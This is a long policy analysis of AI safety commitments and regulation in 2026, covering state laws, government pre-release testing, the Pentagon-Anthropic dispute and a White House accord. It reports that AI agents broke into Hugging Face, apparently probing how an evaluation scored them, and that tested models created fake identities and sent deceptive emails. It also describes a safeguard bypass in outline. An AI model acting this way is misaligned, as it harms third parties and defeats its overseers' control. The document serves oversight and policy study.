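SB 53 also makes it somewhat embarrassing to promise less, since a company must publicly justify any weakening of its promises, as under the Seoul commitments, and must cover all ten subjects. These rules do more to stop companies from omitting a subject than from addressing it vaguely. Giving an official or auditor the power to reject an empty framework would address the objection more directly.

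The original bill went a little further in that direction. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, but in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to toughen the law. An expert cited by Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both possible motives, and a tougher law could be worth having either way.

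### What other state laws add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations over amendments, it follows SB 53 closely, but it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office may matter more than the fines, since California has no comparable body whose main job is to read developers' frameworks and ask questions about them.

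Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, a kind of check that California's legislators removed from SB 53. An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether OpenAI had assigned its risk tiers, or whether a promised test lasted four weeks or two days, without waiting for an employee to come forward. But if the auditor only compares a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may also be lenient.

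Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern those who audit or certify AI systems. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its early form, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That would have addressed the incentive to promise less, because developers would have gained this protection by meeting a standard somebody else had written. The danger is that certifiers would compete for developers' business by setting easier standards, and an injured person would then find it harder to sue the developer of a badly tested model.

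All these laws are vulnerable to federal action. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court can strike one down and Congress can override it. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta counted three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI and said he had opposed them all.

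SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A federal law could therefore replace SB 53 with something stronger. Bonta and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate large AI models. If Congress instead displaced the state laws without replacing them, a developer could ignore its own framework and risk only a claim that it had misled or harmed somebody. Such claims would probably survive, because general consumer law applies to every business and a measure aimed at AI regulation might not affect it.

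The uncertainty already affects companies' incentives. To prepare for an audit in 2028, a developer has to keep records of its tests in 2027, and it may not keep them if it expects Congress to cancel the audit.

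## Voluntary government testing before release

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how much outsiders took part in assessing a new model, but a developer can report that none did. Federal officials have asked developers to give them models to test before release. A developer that agrees gives officials access instead of making a public pledge. The terms are mostly private, so officials may know whether the developer met them, but customers and rivals do not.

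### Agreements with the American and British institutes

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company could have gone back on its commitment and withheld a model without breaking the law.

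The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but largely kept its main work of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

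CAISI has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports, so a future administration could close it as easily as the current one renamed it. Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

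The UK AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' consent. Anthropic says the institute helped attack the safeguards on Fable 5 before the model's launch in June 2026. But Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and the institute had no power to require earlier access.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that sets up a second, more secretive process alongside CAISI's agreements. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models reach the threshold to be a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this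 puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The order also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners would get early access so that they could, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

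The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. A developer might give officials a model on 1 September, let selected banks and power companies use it from 1 October, and open it to the public in November. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave officials only two days would still fit the order's wording.

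Trump had abandoned an earlier draft in May that set the review period at 90 days, Tom's Hardware reported. If each day of delay cost a developer $1 million (an invented figure), a full review would cost $30 million under the signed order and $90 million under the draft. The shorter period makes developers more likely to take part but gives testers a third of the time.

The order says that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials still have their powers under other laws, and they used one of them ten days later.

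### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and gave a few cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

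Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

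Government action therefore changed how a frontier model behaves, an effect that has not been shown for most voluntary commitments. But the pre-launch tests had not led anyone to block the technique, and officials took the model off the market with a legally binding order. If the bypass was minor, as Anthropic says, they withdrew a widely used product for little benefit. Otherwise, testers spent thousands of hours and either missed a serious problem or failed to get it fixed.

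It is also unclear what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue (InfoQ, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Ensuring such alignment could involve much more than fixing one bypass.

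OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example of a voluntary review delaying a release. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in late June officials asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of partners, the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. Axios's source said the government would approve the partners, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who they were. The preview began on 26 June, and OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July.

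DW (2026), citing Axios, reported that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth". He also called the government's technical capabilities impressive. His account suggests the testing was substantive, but "many changes" could mean anything from retrained safeguards to a revised launch plan.

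OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it received the request while Fable 5 was still off the market, so it knew what officials could do to a model that worried them. Japanese companies that receive administrative guidance are in a similar position. OpenAI complied but said the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Anthropic went further and asked for a law. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

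Such a process would need a way to decide which findings justify a delay. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because older models could do the same work. A shared scale would make the government's decisions easier to predict, although the companies writing it would benefit from a high threshold for delay.

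### A rulebook for participants only

Semafor reported that the framework the order called for was expected to mirror these informal reviews. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed these companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish the text and that companies that were not invited did not know what was in it.

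Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models appear to be left out.

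| Information | Companies in the process | Other developers and the public |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's terms | Yes | Only from leaks |
| The benchmark and threshold | When officials think it appropriate | Not unless officials choose to share them |
| Who the trusted partners are | Partly, since developers help to choose them | Only if somebody announces it |
| Whether officials tested a given model | For their own models | Only if the developer or the government says so |
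| What the tests found | For their own models, if officials tell them | Only if the developer or the government says so |

Smaller developers complain that a company that was not briefed has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Those that make open-weight models also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, although being excluded lets them release models without waiting for a review. Excluding open-weight models is a strange choice on safety grounds, though, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

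There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing it would tell criminals and foreign governments which hacking abilities American officials fear most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Developers also need to know that officials will protect their trade secrets. But the government could publish how long a review lasts, how it chooses trusted partners and what happens after a bad result without revealing the tests. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

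Critics with otherwise different aims have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government would not disclose the criteria, the companies or the reasoning behind its decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

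Secrecy also makes a shared commitment less reassuring to rivals. The companies at the briefing can form some expectation of how the others will behave, but a developer that was not there learns nothing that would make it more careful.

The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order doesn't require officials to announce which models they have designated, so outsiders can't tell how often they have applied it.

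### How much the testers can learn

Government testers often get better access than the outside experts described in most company reports. NIST says developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, which lets it measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where specialists can use information they could never share with a company. In June Anthropic promised its government partners early access to models and safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power.

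In July 2026, such access allowed the UK institute to test Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, while they were connected to the internet and with important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Some partners were already using Mythos 5 by then, so the finding came too late to affect its first release. The tests had also caused the problem they uncovered, and the institute is now building stronger controls for its tests.

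The British institute published that result. American officials, by contrast, told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Whether testers have enough time depends on how much of the 30 days they get. The full period contains about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU's code gives as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This lets officials test what customers will use, but by then the company may have booked the computing power and promised the model to customers, so a serious flaw is expensive to fix.

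The largest gap is models that a company uses only internally. The order counts the 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so the expectation of government access may never apply to a model that the company doesn't plan to release. This matters because an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI's agreements cover such models better, since some of those it has tested remain unreleased, but CAISI depends on developers to tell it that they exist.

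The framework may restrict internal use during a review. According to Nolan, submitted models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". She takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company would have to sacrifice most internal use of its best model for up to a month. But the order also calls for protection against insiders while the government has a model, so "employees" could mean government employees.

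### When a company skips the test

Suppose a developer chooses to release a model with strong hacking abilities without a review. It has broken no rule, because the framework is voluntary. Officials would probably notice if the company was well known, and could ask for access afterwards or turn to export controls. Customers would not notice, because they don't know the threshold for review. In the incentive condition, q may therefore be fairly high for officials, but it is close to zero for everyone whose goodwill makes up V. Any penalty depends on whether officials want to impose one.

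Officials may have reasons not to judge a model impartially. A government that wants American companies to stay ahead of China may not want to delay an important launch, and the NSA may value a model's hacking abilities for its own work. Officials might also treat a company they dislike more harshly than one they favour. These possibilities can damage the credibility of the process even if none of them is true, because outsiders cannot rule them out.

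A developer can reduce the problem by making its promise public. Anthropic has committed to give officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. If it released such a model without giving officials early access, a former employee or an official could expose the breach, and regulators might treat the promise as deceptive. But Anthropic decides which advances are material, and the promise doesn't specify how many days of access officials will get.

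An independent check on the government would help more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money. But many rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking.

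The government could also publish a short notice with each release, giving the dates of the review, the version tested and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The public could then see when a company had skipped the test or allowed only two days for it, without learning anything about the benchmark.

Officials have since shown some interest in stronger checks. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The group is considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently. It is also considering mandatory incident reports and has 120 days to make its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force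 the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The deadline is therefore about the beginning of February 2027.

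## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions

Officials who review a model before its release may ask the developer for more safeguards. But in the winter of 2025–26 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove two limits on the use of its model, Claude. The limits barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic refused, the department excluded it from defence work, and Anthropic sued.

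### From a contract term to a blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A version for national security customers had looser terms than the commercial product and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited the two disputed uses. With these restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic could not access the deployed model or see what officials asked it, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

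That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and he gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential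 to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here."

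### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its contract also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its published wording on weapons required human control wherever law or department policy already did. OpenAI also planned to run its models only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". A few days after announcing the agreement, OpenAI added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work.

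The difference matters most when a use is dangerous but legal. Suppose the Pentagon changed its policy to let a drone attack without human approval once a senior official had certified the system. Anthropic's terms would still forbid the use of Claude in that drone. A contract term that follows department policy might allow it, unless the contract fixed the policy as it stood at signing, as OpenAI said its contract did. OpenAI's technical controls might also stop the use, and they could detect misuse that Anthropic would miss because it could not monitor the deployed model.

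### Who decides what the military may do

The government's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and both can lose office over their mistakes, but nobody elected Amodei. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If each supplier could add its own rules to the law, a future company with different politics might refuse to support a war that Congress had authorised.

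There is also a practical argument that a commander can't plan around a tool whose maker might object halfway through an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the two limits at a meeting in December 2025, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying critical systems while reserving control over their lawful uses.

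Anthropic argued that it knew Claude's failures better than its customers did, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. It also argued that legality was an inadequate test for surveillance, because existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. The exceptions he wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

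A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them. But a department with no current plans for a use may still want to keep the option open, and a company may want the limit in case those plans change.

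Both sides' central claims are compatible. The government is entitled to decide how to fight and to buy from another supplier, and a company is entitled to decline to sell. Anthropic's offer to stop working with the Pentagon would have satisfied both principles, except that contractors could have kept using Claude in systems they built for the Pentagon. It is harder to decide what else a government is entitled to do to a company that refuses.

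### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

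| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotaging, maliciously adding functions or otherwise subverting a system | Much the same, but also "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, and nothing suggested that Anthropic would sabotage its model | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The department acted on the refusal of a contract term |
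| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The appeals court's decision depends largely on the word "manipulate". The majority held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse tasks, and that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges noted that Claude had refused government requests more than once. Lin had found that in one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the case before her, the department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other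 AI model whose workings are opaque.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not pose a supply-chain risk under the statute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her objection matters for other companies because every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, refusing to help design a pathogen also counts as manipulation. The secretary would still have to find that national security required excluding the supplier and that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the majority reviewed those findings deferentially.

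For now, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

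### The two-sided commitment problem

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, examines a similar problem in English public finance. A state strong enough to enforce promises can also break its own or make others break theirs. The Stuart kings extracted forced loans, repaid them late and dismissed inconvenient judges, so lenders had little reason to trust them. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained firmer control of taxation and judges became harder to remove. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast attribute to lenders' new confidence. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) later found that British borrowing costs stayed high for decades, so the new institutions may have earned trust more slowly than North and Weingast thought.

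The public needs a reason to believe that an AI developer will keep its promise under pressure, and the developer needs a reason to believe that the state won't punish it for doing so.

The Pentagon first accepted Anthropic's two limits in a contract that a court could have enforced against it, but its policy later changed. An ordinary customer whose policy changes can renegotiate or leave. The government could also label the company a security risk, order unrelated agencies to drop it, threaten its other customers and perhaps compel it to supply the product. Lin drew a similar distinction, finding that the government had acted as a sovereign rather than a buyer.

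These extra powers raised the cost of keeping the promise, c in the incentive condition. Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million in revenue. With the wider measures in force, it expected to lose several billion dollars in 2026. No regulator would have fined it for dropping the limits, so a purely profit-seeking company would have kept them only if losing the goodwill of staff and customers would have cost it even more.

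Courts can reduce this cost. To use invented figures, if a company expects a blacklisting to cost it $2 billion but sees an even chance that a judge will block it before it does any damage, the expected cost falls to $1 billion. Anthropic got its first injunction within a month, but in April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts have therefore protected Anthropic's civilian business much better than its defence business.

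It also helped that both sides had stated their positions publicly, because Lin inferred retaliation by comparing the dates of Anthropic's statements with those of the government's measures. But *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the appeals court's decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If a developer negotiates its limits in private, the public has no way to notice when it abandons them.

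Having several customers also made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, since no single one could ruin it. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic threatened this protection, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the government's measures. The department later conceded that no statute authorised the ban. But the Pentagon also had several suppliers, which made it easier to exclude Anthropic. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two prohibitions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without the leading American models or try to compel the companies. This is another Stag Hunt, and Anthropic's rivals had already shown that they would not hold out with it.

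### Purchasing power for and against safety

Hegseth's memorandum shows how a large customer can weaken safety limits without changing the law. A standard clause applies to every developer that wants military work, and no developer has to announce that it has loosened its limits. In China, where the state is both customer and licensor, developers are even less able to refuse.

Governments can use contracts to strengthen safety too. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment, using prompts that imitate the intended uses, and the department decides whether to install it. Few voluntary commitments give outsiders that much control. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, a Senate bill would also address incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. A contract can also penalize a developer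 without a lawsuit. If an agency withheld $40 million of a $200 million contract until an outside evaluator had finished testing, a developer that skipped the tests to avoid a launch delay would save $30 million but lose $40 million.

### A private term and a public pledge

Anthropic set the restrictions itself, as contract terms for its own product. No government had asked for them and no rival had signed them, so the case is weak evidence of how officials would treat a joint pledge they had brokered. When the Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110, it withdrew support from the 2023 commitments but did not order any company to break them.

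The restrictions also concerned what a customer may do with a model, whereas most government-coordinated commitments concern how a developer tests and secures it. Officials who object to a limit on weapons may still want thorough tests. In April, during the lawsuits, the White House and Anthropic were discussing how to work together on Mythos.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions made anyone safer. If the Pentagon wanted a model for either prohibited use, it could try to get one from another developer, and there is no public evidence that it has used any company's model for these purposes.

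Anthropic kept a promise when the government made doing so very expensive, which is rare evidence of credibility, but that evidence doesn't extend to the company's other promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, the same day Amodei met Hegseth and held to the two limits.

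## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The one-page document describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that build frontier models. Seven months earlier Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and four days before the signing an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company.

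The accord is about today's AI, despite its title. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026).

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Google and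 Meta also disclosed incidents, and cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands more. Many of these may be trivial.

Many earlier safety promises concerned what customers might do with a released model. In the July attack, OpenAI lost control of agents in its own test, so filters on its public products would have made no difference.

By then, some of the companies were asking for binding rules. Anthropic had wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, and on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Three days later, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among developers and international cooperation. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that he and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI development needed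 to slow down.

The government offered a voluntary agreement instead. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### "Should", "will" and "are committed to"

The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, holds the accord, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes nearly all of it. The accord opens by stating the belief that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds trust, then sets out the four layers.

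The first consists of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They apply during training as well as deployment, which makes them wider than the reviews under Executive Order 14409, which are scheduled relative to a planned release. The clause on hacking is the most demanding in the accord, because one more incident like July's would show that a company's controls had failed to meet it.

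Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things. Finally, an independent board committee oversees the work, receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

None of the four layers sets a threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable or requires a company to stop when a model reaches it. The Seoul commitments did both. The four layers also don't require companies to publish anything, whereas the White House commitments of 2023 included public reports on each significant new model.

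How much a signatory has promised depends on the verb.

| Wording | What it applies to | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "believe each company should" | The four layers | Nothing, since a company can hold the belief without acting on it |
| "are committed to doing this" | The same four layers | Never appointing a team, an auditor or a committee, though the text sets no date |
| "will meet regularly" | Joint work on standards and best practices | Holding no meetings for a long time |
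| "may make sense to codify" | Turning the four layers into law | Nothing |

Some news reports left out the "should" and wrote that the companies had agreed to the four layers. This is less inaccurate than it seems, because the signatories call the controls and audits critical in the accord's closing lines and say their companies "are committed to doing this". That wording is firmer than "should" but weaker than "will", since a company that has hired no auditor after two years can still say it is committed to hiring one.

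### A test from foreign investment

Two days after the signing, Connor Martin compared the accord with agreements he used to negotiate for the US government, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin is a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. He explains that the law requires any agreement CFIUS makes to reduce such a risk to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

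Suppose a foreign company wants to buy an American firm that stores hospital records. CFIUS might allow the purchase if the buyer keeps the records on American servers, lets an outside monitor inspect them, and accepts a penalty for each breach. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for breaking an agreement it made when it merged with Sprint. The company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and was slow to report some of the incidents.

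Martin writes that any government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could disprove a statement worded that way. He finds promising ideas in the accord but nothing that legally compels a signatory to change its behaviour. Applying his four criteria in turn shows where the accord falls short.

The accord's controls are aimed at the right danger, since better monitoring might well have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the accord calls only for "robust" controls. One company could have a person watch every test that involves hacking tools while another runs an automatic check once a night, and both could call their controls robust.

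Outsiders can verify fairly easily whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, provided the company names them, but it is much harder for them to verify whether the controls work.

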